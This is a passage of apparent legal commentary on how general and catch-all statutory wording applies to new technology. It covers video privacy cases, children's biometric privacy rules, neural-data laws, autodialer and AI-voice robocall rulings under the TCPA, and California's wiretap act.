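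The law in Yates v. United States (2015) contained neither phrase, but the case shows how much neighboring words can narrow a general term. John Yates, a commercial fisherman, had caught undersized grouper in the Gulf of Mexico. An officer told him to bring the fish back to port, but he had his crew throw them overboard. Prosecutors charged him under a law that Congress passed in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to punish anyone who destroys "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation.

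Yates won by five votes to four, even though a fish is both tangible and an object. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues read "tangible object" in light of "record" and "document", and concluded that it meant an object used to record or preserve information. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He noted, among other things, that the law refers to making "a false entry in" something, which is impossible with a fish. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the dissenters that Congress had chosen broad words to protect all physical evidence.

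Ginsburg's reading excluded fish, but it would cover any information-storage device invented after 2002. The same-kind rule is much less likely to exclude new technology than to exclude things of a different kind.

### From videotapes to streaming

In 1987 a video-store clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 movies rented by Robert Bork, President Reagan's Supreme Court nominee. The resulting article outraged members of both parties, and Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act the next year (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The act prohibits a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing what an identifiable consumer watched, unless the consumer agrees or another exception applies.

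A provider is anyone in the business of renting, selling or delivering "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The same-kind rule is hard to apply here because the list has only one example before its catch-all phrase, and one example doesn't show which of its features matter. A videocassette is a physical object, it holds prerecorded moving pictures, and in 1988 customers usually got it from a shop. A later product could be "similar" in some of these ways but not in others.

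Viewers of the streaming service Hulu brought this question to a federal court in California. They alleged that Hulu had let an analytics company, KISSmetrics, place code on their computers that revived cookies they had deleted, and that Hulu had shared their viewing choices with advertising networks and social media companies. Hulu argued that the suit should be dismissed because Hulu was not a video tape service provider, any disclosures were incidental to its ordinary business, and its users were not "consumers" (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2012).

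Judge Laurel Beeler rejected all three in August 2012. Hulu's remaining argument on the first point was that the act never mentions digital distribution, according to her summary (quoted in Courthouse News). She remarked that nobody had yet coined that term in 1988. She held that the catch-all phrase "is about the video content, not about how that content was delivered" (Mondaq, 2012). She also relied on the legislative history, which suggested to her that Congress meant the act to keep up with new formats (JD Supra).

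Beeler thus focused on the cassette's moving pictures and disregarded its physical form and the shop that rented it out. This choice fits the purpose of the act well. Bork's embarrassment had nothing to do with the physical form of the films, and a list of streamed movies reveals as much about a person as a list of rented ones.

The other words of the definition still limit what it covers. "Prerecorded" seems to exclude live broadcasts, even when the same service also streams films. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the act does not cover a cinema chain's ticket sales, because showing a film in a theater is not renting, selling or delivering it. A film shown in a cinema is plainly audiovisual, but the catch-all phrase extends only the kinds of material covered, and the claim failed on the verbs that came before it.

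Hulu's viewers lost their case despite the broad reading of the phrase. In March 2015, Beeler granted Hulu judgment without a trial (*In re: Hulu Privacy Litigation*). The viewers had no proof that Hulu *knowingly* sent Facebook information showing which videos they watched, as Hautala reported in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

### The dispute moves to "consumer"

Beeler had also held that people who used Hulu without paying could be consumers, a point that Halpert and Lucente (2012) highlighted for companies with free services. The definition of "consumer" became much more important once news sites, sports leagues and shops put videos on their pages. Many of these sites also contain the Meta Pixel, code that reports visitors' activity to Facebook. Balls and Strikes' *The Supreme Court's Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found the pixel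 on the sites of more than half the companies in the S&P 500.

In 2022, Michael Salazar signed up for a free newsletter from Paramount's 247Sports.com and watched videos on the site. He alleges that the pixel sent Facebook each video's title and web address along with his Facebook ID, and that Facebook used this information to show him targeted ads. The act defines a consumer as a renter, purchaser or "subscriber of goods or services from a video tape service provider". A trial judge dismissed his suit because he had subscribed to a newsletter and not to anything audiovisual, and a divided panel of the Sixth Circuit agreed in April 2025.

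The federal appeals courts have split evenly on this point. Bailey Glasser's *Supreme Court to Hear BG Appeal*, a notice from Salazar's own lawyers, dates the first ruling to October 2024, when the Second Circuit sided with him in a separate suit against the National Basketball Association. The court held that a subscriber to any of a provider's goods or services is a consumer. Faegre Drinker's *From Blockbuster to Browser* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit agreed with the Second, and the District of Columbia Circuit with the Sixth. In January 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to resolve the split, having never interpreted the act before, according to Smith Anderson's *U.S. Supreme Court to Decide Major Privacy Case*.

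The official question before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026) is only whether "goods or services" covers everything a video tape service provider offers or just its audiovisual products. According to the Court's statement of the question, both lower courts assumed that Paramount was such a provider. The justices therefore do not have to decide whether clips on a sports site are "similar" to videocassettes, though several of them were evidently thinking about it.

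Salazar argues mainly from the act's structure. Congress used three different descriptions in neighboring definitions: the provider deals in cassettes or similar materials, the protected information concerns "specific video materials or services", and the consumer obtains "goods or services". At the hearing on October 14, 2026, Salazar's lawyer, Joshua Hammack, pointed to these differences and told the justices that Congress "put audiovisual limitations where it wanted them" (U.S. Supreme Court, transcript of *Michael Salazar, Petitioner, v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports*, 2026). On Salazar's reading, the act remains narrow enough because a company is liable only if it discloses what a person watched, whatever the person bought.

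He also mentioned that Congress had amended the act in 2013 to let companies get consent online, in advance, for up to two years. The amendment counts against the view that the act belongs only to the era of video rental shops, because Congress had a clear opportunity to limit the definitions to physical tapes while adapting the consent rules to the internet, and did not do so.

Paramount argues that "goods or services" takes its meaning from the kind of business that provides them. *Does a video store privacy law apply online?* (Mark, 2026) describes an example from the company's brief, in which someone buys a bandanna from Paramount and separately watches free videos unrelated to bandannas. Salazar's reading would make that person a consumer with a claim for $2,500. According to *Media Company Asks High Court To Narrow VPPA Consumer Definition* (Mealey's, 2026), Paramount also contends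 that Salazar would turn a targeted law on video rentals into a general law on internet privacy.

The bandanna example is effective because the purchase seems irrelevant to the harm. But Paramount's reading also has an arbitrary result. Two people can watch the same clips on the same page and have the same data sent to Facebook, yet only the one with a video subscription can sue. The definition made more sense in 1988, when getting a video from a provider usually meant renting or buying a tape. Now that people can watch free video online, the right to sue under either reading can depend on a purchase or subscription that wasn't needed to watch the video.

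Several justices seemed to favor limits. Justice Clarence Thomas asked whether it wasn't "natural" to read a video provider's goods and services as video-related. Chief Justice John Roberts recalled a favorite hypothetical of retired Justice Breyer's, in which a park bans pets and a visitor has a snail in his pocket. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any company with a short video on its website would be a provider, giving the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A as an example. Hammack answered that a company must be "engaged in the business" of delivering such materials, which would exclude a restaurant that only posts a few videos.

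Balls and Strikes reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the Court "textualist" but "usually not a literalist Court", and said that Congress in the 1980s was not thinking about data sharing for targeted advertising. His point about Congress resembles Rajib Mitra's argument, dismissed by Easterbrook, that Congress had never thought of radios when it defined "computer". Salazar's case is arguably closer to what Congress had in mind than Mitra's was, since a company told an outsider what a named person had watched. Kagan called the language "relatively clear" and told Paramount's lawyer, Paul Clement, that companies could either get consent or stop selling people's private information. Clement replied that some would put everything behind a paywall.

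Observers disagreed about the likely result. Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several justices as hesitant, and Mark's report was similar, but Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the Court would probably side with Salazar. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports* (2025) showed no decision as of November 20, 2026.

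A ruling for either side would leave Beeler's reading of "similar audio visual materials" in place, unless the justices go beyond the question they accepted. People who pay for a streaming service would be consumers even under Paramount's test, because they subscribe to something audiovisual. The catch-all phrase allowed the act to cover streaming, and the litigation then moved to the definition of "consumer", which had no such phrase and whose drafters saw no need for one.

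### The children's privacy rule

Legislatures seldom explain why they chose "such as" over "including". Federal agencies have to respond to public comments when they write rules, so their reasons are easier to find. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, left a detailed record when it amended its children's privacy rule in 2025.

The rule carries out the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. Websites and apps directed at children under 13, and other services that know they are collecting data from them, must notify parents and usually get their consent before collecting a child's personal information. The act gives examples of personal information, such as a name or email address, and lets the FTC add any other identifier that it determines "permits the physical or online contacting of a specific individual". In 2024 the agency proposed adding biometric identifiers.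 The final wording differs from the proposal in two places.

| Part of the definition | 2024 proposal | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "can be used for the automated or semi-automated recognition of an individual" | Unchanged |
| Words before the examples | "including" | "such as" |
| First group of examples | Fingerprints, handprints, retina and iris patterns, genetic data | Unchanged in substance |
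| Last group of examples | "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data" | Voiceprints, gait patterns, facial templates, faceprints |

Some commenters wanted a longer list. A consortium on learning engineering at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, suggested adding brain-wave patterns from brain-computer interfaces, heart-rate patterns, typing patterns and mouse movements. Others asked for vein recognition and typing cadence. A coalition of state attorneys general proposed a catch-all for "other unique biological, physical, or behavioral patterns or characteristics", together with any data generated from them. The FTC adopted none of these additions.

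Industry groups objected to the words "data derived from". The kidSAFE program, which certifies children's products under the rule, asked whether the phrase would cover a child's movements in a virtual reality game, an analysis of how well a child pronounces certain sounds, or the transcript of a conversation with a toy. A software trade group worried about skill assessments in reading apps that record a child's voice. All of these are literally derived from voice or movement, but most would not help anyone recognize the child.

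The FTC conceded that the phrase might be too broad and include data that "cannot currently be used to identify and contact a specific individual". It said it had meant to cover fingerprint and face templates, so it deleted the phrase and named voiceprints, facial templates, faceprints and gait patterns instead. An example can settle a dispute that a general phrase would leave to the courts. Google had argued in Illinois that a template made from a photograph was not a "scan of face geometry", and a company could hardly make that argument under a rule that lists "facial templates".

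Other industry commenters asked the FTC to replace "can be used" with "is used", so that the rule would cover a biometric identifier only if a company used it to recognize people. The FTC refused because the statute refers to "individually identifiable" information and to identifiers that permit contact, and neither depends on what a company does with the data. A Social Security number counts as personal information even if the company holding it never uses it. The FTC also reasoned that a test of actual use would give companies more opportunity to collect sensitive data and keep it for later, and would make the rule harder to enforce.

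The FTC changed "including" to "such as" in response to comments, although it had always regarded the examples as non-exhaustive. One group had suggested "includes but is not limited to", while a cable and internet trade association wanted a specific list. The FTC rejected a complete list because it "would not provide the flexibility necessary to respond to the rapid pace" of development in biometric recognition. The Supreme Court reads both "including" and "such as" as introducing illustrations, so the new wording probably changes the rule's scope very little. However, companies can no longer argue that "including" introduced a complete list.

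The words "can be used" are likely to matter more, because what data can be used for depends on the available software. V. Nair and colleagues, whose 2023 study the FTC cites, identified individuals among more than 50,000 virtual reality users with 94 percent accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movements. These movements are not gait, and the rule does not name them. But if software can recognize a child from them, they meet the rule's test and closely resemble its listed examples. The motion data that worried kidSAFE could therefore fall under the rule even though the FTC deleted the phrase kidSAFE objected to. Typing patterns could qualify in the same way.

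The drawback of this flexibility for companies is that data can become biometric after they collect it. A toy maker may collect data that identifies nobody, and then find that it counts as biometric because a researcher published a better method to identify people. The word "currently" in the FTC's explanation suggests that the agency expected what counts as biometric to change.

The agency was more cautious about things that do not resemble a fingerprint or a face template. It asked whether an avatar generated from a child's photograph should count as personal information in its own right, even if the company never received the photograph. It decided against this, partly because it lacked evidence that avatars identify individuals and partly because companies could not easily tell which avatars came from real children. It also refused to cover inferences about a child drawn from other sources,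 since the act regulates information collected *from* a child. An avatar counts when a company collects it from a child and combines it with a listed identifier, but the phrase "such as" does not extend the list to avatars on their own.

The act also requires every addition to permit someone to contact a specific individual. Commenters objected that a fingerprint or a way of walking doesn't permit this. The FTC answered that companies could combine biometric identifiers with profiles to send a particular child targeted advertisements, which it regards as online contact. This is plausible for a face template linked to an account, but a template is a much less direct means of contact than an email address, and a company challenging the rule would probably raise that difference first.

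### Why two states named neural data

Companies now sell headbands and earbuds that measure the brain's electrical activity, for instance to help people sleep, meditate or concentrate. Federal medical privacy law generally covers health-care providers and insurers, not the makers of these devices. The Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, examined the policies of 30 of these companies and reported in April 2024 that 29 appeared to have access to customers' neural data with no meaningful limits. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law that month, and California did so in September. Colorado's legislators emphasized that brain data can reveal a person's health, emotions and mental states.

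California's older wording already covered some of this. Its privacy law defines "personal information" to include any data that a company can reasonably link to a person, so customers could already ask a headset maker to disclose or delete their recordings. Stricter rules for *sensitive* information applied to biometric information that a company processed to identify someone. The definition of biometric information is open, since it "includes, but is not limited to" images of the face and iris, typing rhythms, gait and several other items. A company that used brain waves as a password would have had trouble arguing that they differed in kind from typing rhythms.

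The definition does not cover data from a headset that scores its wearer's concentration, because the company already knows who its customer is and does not use brain waves to identify them. Adding examples to the list would not change that. A separate category for health information might cover a device that tracks a sleep disorder, but it is doubtful whether it would cover a concentration score. California therefore made neural data a separate category, with no requirement that the company use it to identify anyone. The category excludes information that a company infers from non-neural sources, such as a guess about someone's mood based on browsing history.

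Colorado's amendment achieved less. The state's privacy regulations already had an open list of biometric identifiers, ending with a catch-all for other unique biological, physical or behavioral patterns. The legislature added a new category, "biological data", which "includes neural data", but limited it to data that a company uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". On the most natural reading, neural data must meet this condition too, so the amendment mostly repeats what the regulations covered and does not cover the concentration score. A customer could argue that "includes" adds all neural data, whatever its use. The findings about emotions and mental states would support this argument, but the text makes it difficult to sustain.

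The children's rule might do better with the same headset, although the FTC declined to list brain waves. If software could recognize a child from the recordings, the phrase "can be used" would cover them even if the company only measured concentration. This wording would not cover data that revealed a child's mood but could not identify the child.

Open wording can therefore extend a law to new formats or measurements without an amendment. This is how a law that lists videotapes came to cover streaming, and how one that lists fingerprints could cover brain waves used as a password. Open wording rarely extends a law to a different kind of harm, because courts and agencies infer the kind of harm covered from the listed examples and from the condition that all of them must meet. California did not protect brain data that reveals a state of mind until it named that data and dropped the condition.

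## Is it safer to describe a mechanism or a function?

Instead of naming technologies one by one, a legislature can describe how they work or what they do. Sun and colleagues found both approaches in existing definitions of AI systems, sometimes within the same definition. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 allows an unusually direct comparison, because Congress used one of each in a single prohibition. The act bars using "any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice" to call cell phones, hospital rooms and emergency lines, unless the call is for an emergency or the person called has consented. People can sue for at least $500 per call, and for up to three times that if the violation was willful or knowing.

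In the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, Congress defined an autodialer by one of its components, a number generator. It left "artificial or prerecorded voice" undefined, and that phrase describes only what the person called hears, whatever machine produces it.

### From random numbers to stored lists

The component made sense in 1991. As the Ninth Circuit's *Marks v. Crunch San Diego, LLC* (2018) recounts, a single autodialer could ring up to 1,000 phones and play a recording to each. Telemarketers programmed the machines to dial large blocks of numbers in sequence or random ten-digit numbers, so their calls reached hospitals and emergency services along with everyone else. Some machines held the line until the recording ended, even if the person hung up. A member of Congress described a New York mother who tried to call an ambulance for her injured child and found a computer call occupying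 her phone.

Congress defined an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" both "to store or produce telephone numbers to be ..." and to dial those numbers.

Telemarketers then stopped guessing numbers, and by 2003 many used predictive dialers, which call numbers from a stored list and estimate when someone will answer and an agent will be free to talk. A predictive dialer can disturb as many people as the older machines did, but it doesn't need to generate telephone numbers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the act, tried to keep the definition current through a series of rulings.

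| Year | How the FCC read the definition |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Predictive dialers qualify, because with the right software they have the capacity to dial random or sequential numbers |
| 2012 | Equipment qualifies if it dials without human intervention, even from a calling list |
| 2015 | "Capacity" includes functions that someone could add later, such as through new software |

The FCC reasoned that Congress wanted to reduce automated calls, and that excluding a machine merely because it used a list would defeat that aim. It also warned in 2015 that, on a narrower view of capacity, "little or no modern dialing equipment would fit the statutory definition." The agency described the problem fairly, but in doing so it also admitted that it was stretching the text.

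### How "capacity" came to include every smartphone

Businesses challenged the 2015 ruling, and in March 2018 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the ruling's account of autodialers (*ACA Int'l v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n*). The court started from the undisputed fact that anyone can turn a smartphone into an autodialer by installing an app. If capacity includes functions that an app could add, every smartphone is already an autodialer. The FCC also took the view that any call from such a device counts, even if the caller never uses the autodialing function. Someone who got a new acquaintance's number from a mutual friend and texted her a party invitation would then violate federal law and owe at least $500.

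The judges did not replace this with the test of "present" capacity that the businesses wanted. They pointed out that a phone with an autodialer switch has the capacity even while the switch is off, so every reading of "capacity" involves some future change. Whether a device counts depends on how much change it needs, which can range from flipping a switch to rebuilding the machine. The FCC's only example of a device too remote from an autodialer to count was a rotary-dial phone.

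The court also found that the FCC had contradicted itself about whether an autodialer must be able to generate numbers. Judge Sri Srinivasan thought the agency might be free to adopt either answer, but could not adopt both in the same order.

The FCC could have avoided much of this trouble by interpreting the verb "using" more narrowly. A dissenting commissioner argued that a person makes a call "using" an autodialer only when the autodialing features place the call. On that reading, an app that someone might install would not matter until they installed and used it. The businesses had not raised the point, so the court left it undecided.

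Six months later the Ninth Circuit chose between the two answers, holding that a device that stores numbers and dials them automatically is an autodialer. Jordan Marks had joined a gym, Crunch Fitness, and received three promotional texts in eleven months from a system that sent messages to stored numbers at scheduled times. The judges found the definition ambiguous "on its face" and turned to the rest of the act. Congress had allowed autodialed calls to people who consented, which suggested to the judges that an autodialer could work from a list of those people. In 2015 Congress had also exempted calls to collect government debts, which also go to known individuals, and had left the definition unchanged even though the FCC was applying it to lists. The court rejected the gym's argument that the system was not fully automatic because people entered the numbers, reasoning that someone has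 to switch on any machine.

Consumer advocates welcomed the decision. The NCLC's *Groundbreaking New Ninth Circuit TCPA Decision* noted that the ruling covered the predictive dialers most robocallers were using by then.

### What the comma did in Duguid

Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him to warn of logins to an account linked to his number. He tried to stop the messages and failed, then sued. Facebook replied that its system sent texts to particular stored numbers and contained no random or sequential number generator. The parties read the definition as follows:

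- **Facebook:** an autodialer must use a number generator either to store numbers or to produce them.
- **Duguid:** an autodialer must either store numbers, by any means, or produce them with a number generator.

During the argument in December 2020, Justice Thomas asked at what point the Court should simply say that "this statute is an ill fit for current technology" (Fox Rothschild, *At what point do we simply say*, 2020). In April 2021 all nine justices sided with Facebook.

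Justice Sonia Sotomayor's Supreme Court opinion in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) relies first on grammar. A modifier at the end of a series normally applies to the whole series, and "store or produce" is a short, unified phrase with one object. The comma before "using" also suggests that the modifier applies to both verbs, because it separates the modifier from both. Duguid invoked a rival rule that a modifier applies only to the last item before it. Sotomayor answered that this rule does not suit a unified list and that, in any case, the last item before the modifier is "telephone numbers to be called", not "produce".

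Facebook's reading is awkward because a number generator makes numbers but does not store them. Sotomayor suggested in a footnote that a machine might use a generator to choose the order in which to pick numbers from a "preproduced list", and store them to dial later. Justice Alito agreed with the result but distrusted the grammatical argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito Pokes Justice Sotomayor Over Canons of Construction* quotes him as suspecting that a final modifier sometimes applies to every verb in a list and sometimes only to the last, and as saying that readers can usually tell which from the sense.

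Facebook's reading made more sense, mainly because of cell phones. Nearly all cell phones can store and dial numbers, so Duguid's reading would have made their owners autodialer operators. Speed dialing or an automatic text reply could then have led to liability, as SCOTUSblog explains. Sotomayor added that random and sequential dialing had caused the harms that worried Congress, such as blocked emergency lines, and that Congress had meant to "use a scalpel".

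Duguid's last argument was that number generators were a "senescent technology", so a definition tied to them would soon cover nothing. Sotomayor replied that the Court could not rewrite the act to update it, whether or not the technology was dying out. Her ruling is consistent with Easterbrook's on radios, because both judges applied the words Congress chose, although those words were general in his case and named a specific part in hers.

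### Autodialer claims after 2021

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, predicted a surge of automated calls and asked Congress to update the definition. Senator Ed Markey, who co-authored the act, and Representative Anna Eshoo also responded immediately, according to *Focus Turns to Congress as Justices Narrow TCPA Liability*.

Plaintiffs first tried to use Sotomayor's footnote. *Turning the TCPA Tide* (Brennan, Sura and colleagues, 2021), a report for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, treated it as one of the main legal issues left by the decision. In *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC* (2022), David Borden had asked for insurance quotes online and then received marketing texts. He claimed that the sender's software used a sequential number generator to choose the order in which it texted people on its list. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because "number" means a telephone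 number throughout the definition. Otherwise, the judges wrote, Congress would have created a "confusion sandwich", with telephone numbers at both ends and some other number in the middle.

The literal words of the footnote supported Borden's reading, but it would have made liability depend on whether a programmer shuffled a list or worked down it alphabetically, which the person who gets the text message cannot tell. A definition tied to a component invites such arguments because lawyers on both sides look for the component, or its absence, in software that does the same thing either way.

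Suits over modern systems still fail under the definition. In 2026 a court dismissed a claim against Delta Air Lines by a man who had texted the company and objected to its automated replies. TCPAWorld's *Delta Sticks the Landing* (2026) reports that the court quoted Duguid on the danger of covering any system that merely stores known numbers and sends messages to them. Neither Delta's texts nor Facebook's security alerts were the nuisance Congress had in mind, but the same reasoning also protects a company that sends thousands of unwanted advertisements to numbers on a list it bought.

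Florida's legislature reacted quickly, passing a telemarketing law in 2021 that covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. This wording describes what a system does and does not mention a generator. Businesses complained that almost any modern phone system either selects or dials automatically, and in 2023 the legislature changed "or" to "and". The Institute for Legal Reform's *Expanding Litigation Pathways* (2024), also from the Chamber of Commerce, presents such state laws as a way around Duguid and notes that robocalls in Florida rose after the law passed. But that increase is weak evidence about the wording, because callers who already ignore the law will do so however it is worded.

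### "Artificial or prerecorded voice"

Sotomayor had answered the fear of more robocalls by pointing to the act's separate ban on calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. Constitutional Law Reporter notes that this ban applies whatever equipment dials the number. A New Jersey ruling of May 2026, reported by the National Law Review, confirms that a plaintiff suing under it does not need to prove that anyone used an autodialer.

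AI first seriously tested the phrase in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls before the presidential primary in a voice that imitated President Joe Biden. The FCC ordered the company that originated the calls to stop. On February 8 it released a unanimous declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Cooley's *FCC* (2024) describes the ruling as confirming that AI-generated voices are already "artificial" under the act.

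The FCC reasoned that an AI voice is artificial because "a person is not speaking", as quoted by JD Supra. The ruling covers "current AI technologies that generate human voices". Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) adds that the act still applies when a live agent operates the voice from behind the scenes. Companies can still use AI voices if they get consent, which must be in writing for telemarketing.

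The agency had spent twelve years trying to fit predictive dialers into the autodialer definition, and lost. It dealt with voice cloning within weeks of the Biden calls, because the 1991 phrase depends on whether a human is speaking, not on how a machine makes the voice. That can be hard to prove. A good clone sounds like a person, so a listener may be unable to tell that the act applies.

One of the original reasons for the ban also fits AI poorly. The 1991 Senate report, quoted in Marks's case, objected that automated calls "cannot interact with the customer except in preprogrammed ways". An AI agent can answer questions and respond to an irritated customer. But it still lets a company place huge numbers of calls without paying people to make them, and the person called still cannot complain to a human being, a problem the report also mentioned. Congress might well have banned calls from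 conversational machines too, but it had no such machines to consider.

In a later notice, the FCC (2024) proposed a separate category, the "AI-generated call", to require callers to disclose their use of AI. It defined the category partly by techniques, naming machine learning, predictive algorithms and large language models. A definition that names techniques would need far more updating than the word "artificial".

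Callers have mostly treated the 2024 ruling as settled, even though courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the act. In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC for a waiver to send political messages to cell phones in AI voices without consent. It did not ask the agency to find that an AI voice is not artificial. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, urged the agency to refuse the waiver, and Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) cites a spokesperson who told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on the request. Plaintiffs are also using the provision against commercial callers. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action against law firms accused of seeking clients with AI-generated calls.

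Several rulings depended on the words around "voice". In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered a text from the Republican National Committee with a video attached. According to Troutman's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026), the court held that the text was a call but that the sender had not initiated it using a prerecorded voice, because the recipient had to press play. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) explains that the provision regulates how someone makes or initiates a call, not everything that accompanies it. JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call Does Not* reports that a federal court in Illinois took a similar view of a live operator who played a recording partway through a conversation. A salesperson could therefore place a call personally and then hand it to an AI agent. The FCC's remark about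 live agents concerns someone who controls the voice, so it may not settle that case.

The word "call" has been harder to apply to new technology than "voice". The FCC decided in 2003 that "call" includes text messages. But in August 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that a text is not a "telephone call" under the part of the act that lets people sue over do-not-call violations (WilmerHale, *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls*, 2026). A Georgia court had reached the same result in February (Hogan Lovells, *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims*). In June a court in Texas ruled against a man who had sued over two "pre-recorded text messages", holding that the voice provision did not cover them (TCPAWorld, *CASE DISMISSED*, 2026).

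### A wiretapping law meets the website

California's Invasion of Privacy Act shows what can happen when functional wording has fewer limits. The legislature passed it in 1967 out of concern about new eavesdropping devices. Section 631 applies to anyone who taps a telephone line "by means of any machine, instrument, or contrivance, or in any other manner". It also applies to anyone who, without the consent of all parties, reads or tries to learn the contents of a message in transit. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss.

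In 2022 the Ninth Circuit said in an unpublished decision, Javier v. Assurance IQ, that section 631 applies to internet communications. Florentino Javier had filled in a form for an insurance quote while another company's software recorded what he did on the page. Thousands of websites use similar tools to record visits, run chat windows or measure advertising, and the sites' owners began to face lawsuits and settlement demands.

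The main dispute is over who counts as an eavesdropper. A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so a website may record its own visitors, but its software supplier may be an outsider. In Graham v. Noom, decided in 2021, Judge Beeler likened a supplier that only stored data for its client to a tape recorder rather than an outsider. When Javier's case returned to the trial court in 2023, Judge Charles Breyer adopted a broader test. He held that a supplier is an outsider if it is capable of using the communications for its own purposes, whether or not it does so. He reasoned that one clause of the section prohibits reading a message and another prohibits using its contents, so a court should not add a requirement of use to the first.

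Judge Rita Lin applied the capability test to AI in Ambriz v. Google in February 2025. The plaintiffs had phoned the customer service lines of companies such as Hulu, Home Depot and Verizon. They alleged that, without their knowledge, Google's software listened to the calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that it only supplied a tool to those companies. Lin let the case proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google could use the calls to improve its own AI models. In August 2025 another federal judge in California allowed an eavesdropping claim against ConverseNow by a caller who had spoken directly to its AI assistant, which takes restaurant orders by phone.

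An advantage of the test is that it doesn't depend on what a supplier actually does with a recording, which customers have no way of finding out. But it has the same problem that the D.C. Circuit found in the FCC's "capacity" ruling. Almost any company that processes calls on its own servers is technically able to use those calls for something else. Unless judges give weight to contracts or technical barriers that prevent such use, the test will cover careful and careless suppliers alike.

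A second provision has proved broader still. In 2015 the legislature restricted "pen registers", originally devices that recorded the numbers dialed from a telephone. It borrowed the federal definition, which Congress had widened in 2001 to cover any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". In 2023 a federal judge held in Greenley v. Kochava that tracking software inside a phone app could qualify. Plaintiffs then sued websites over code that records visitors' internet addresses. A website needs that address to send the visitor a page, so a literal reading could make ordinary web traffic illegal. In 2024 a Los Angeles judge dismissed such a suit against Hickory Farms, a food retailer, partly out of concern for the effect such claims could have on internet commerce, but other judges have let similar claims continue.

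Some judges have lost patience with the act. In July 2025, in a case about a chat window on Converse's website, Judge Jay Bybee of the Ninth Circuit wrote separately that he would not apply the telephone-tapping clause to the internet unless California's courts or legislature told him to. In October 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria called the act's language "a total mess" that grows worse as courts apply it to new technology, and he urged the legislature to start again. In his case, a woman had visited the website of an eating-disorder clinic, which sent data about her visit to Meta. Chhabria ruled for the clinic on this claim because Meta read the data only after it had arrived, not in transit. His ruling makes liability depend on whether Meta's systems read data fractions of a second before or after it arrives, so a law drafted in functional words can also lead to arguments about mechanism.

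The state Senate had already passed a bill in June 2025, without a dissenting vote, that would exempt data collection for a "commercial business purpose". Privacy groups objected that this would exempt most of the tracking people complain about, and the Assembly postponed the bill until 2026.

### Should laws be technology neutral?

Lawyers call wording "technology neutral" if it does not depend on a particular technology. Legislators like the idea, and it influences how people judge AI laws. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) praises the European Union's definition of an AI system as "future-proof" because it describes abilities and leaves open which kind of AI has them.

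Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch legal scholar, showed in 2006 that the slogan of technology neutrality combines several aims. Legislators may want to treat online and offline conduct alike, avoid favoring one technology over its competitors, or make a law last. These aims can conflict with legal certainty, because the wording that lasts longest is often the least precise. Koops recommended abstract wording only if people can still tell what the law requires of them. In 2007, Chris Reed added that an apparently neutral rule can still favor one technology if no other can currently comply. He doubted that neutrality was always worth pursuing.

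Paul Ohm made a more radical argument in a 2010 article on surveillance law. Legislators writing a privacy statute balance competing interests with particular machines in mind. If they name the technology, the law loses its force as the technology disappears, and they have to reconsider the balance using current facts. Neutral wording stays in force and applies the old balance to machines they never considered. Brad Greenberg extended the criticism in 2016, drawing mainly on copyright law, where Congress had written definitions to cover machines "later developed". He argued that such wording makes legislators speculate about unknown technologies and leaves judges to apply the result.

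California's act supports Ohm's argument. A penalty of $5,000 per violation is reasonable for someone who secretly taps a telephone, but a website with a million visitors could face claims in the billions for using an advertising tool, an amount no legislature chose for that conduct. The Senate's old complaint that machines cannot converse is a milder example of a law's rationale no longer fitting what the law covers.

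The autodialer is a problem for Ohm's theory that legislators will revisit a law once its technology has faded. Florida's legislature did so within months of Duguid, but Congress did not. The Supreme Court had refused to update the definition itself, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had asked Congress to do it, yet courts were still applying the 1991 wording in 2026. The choice between mechanism and function therefore partly determines who benefits when legislators do nothing. Callers have benefited because the federal definition names an outdated component. In California, where the statute's wording does not go out of date, plaintiffs have benefited instead.

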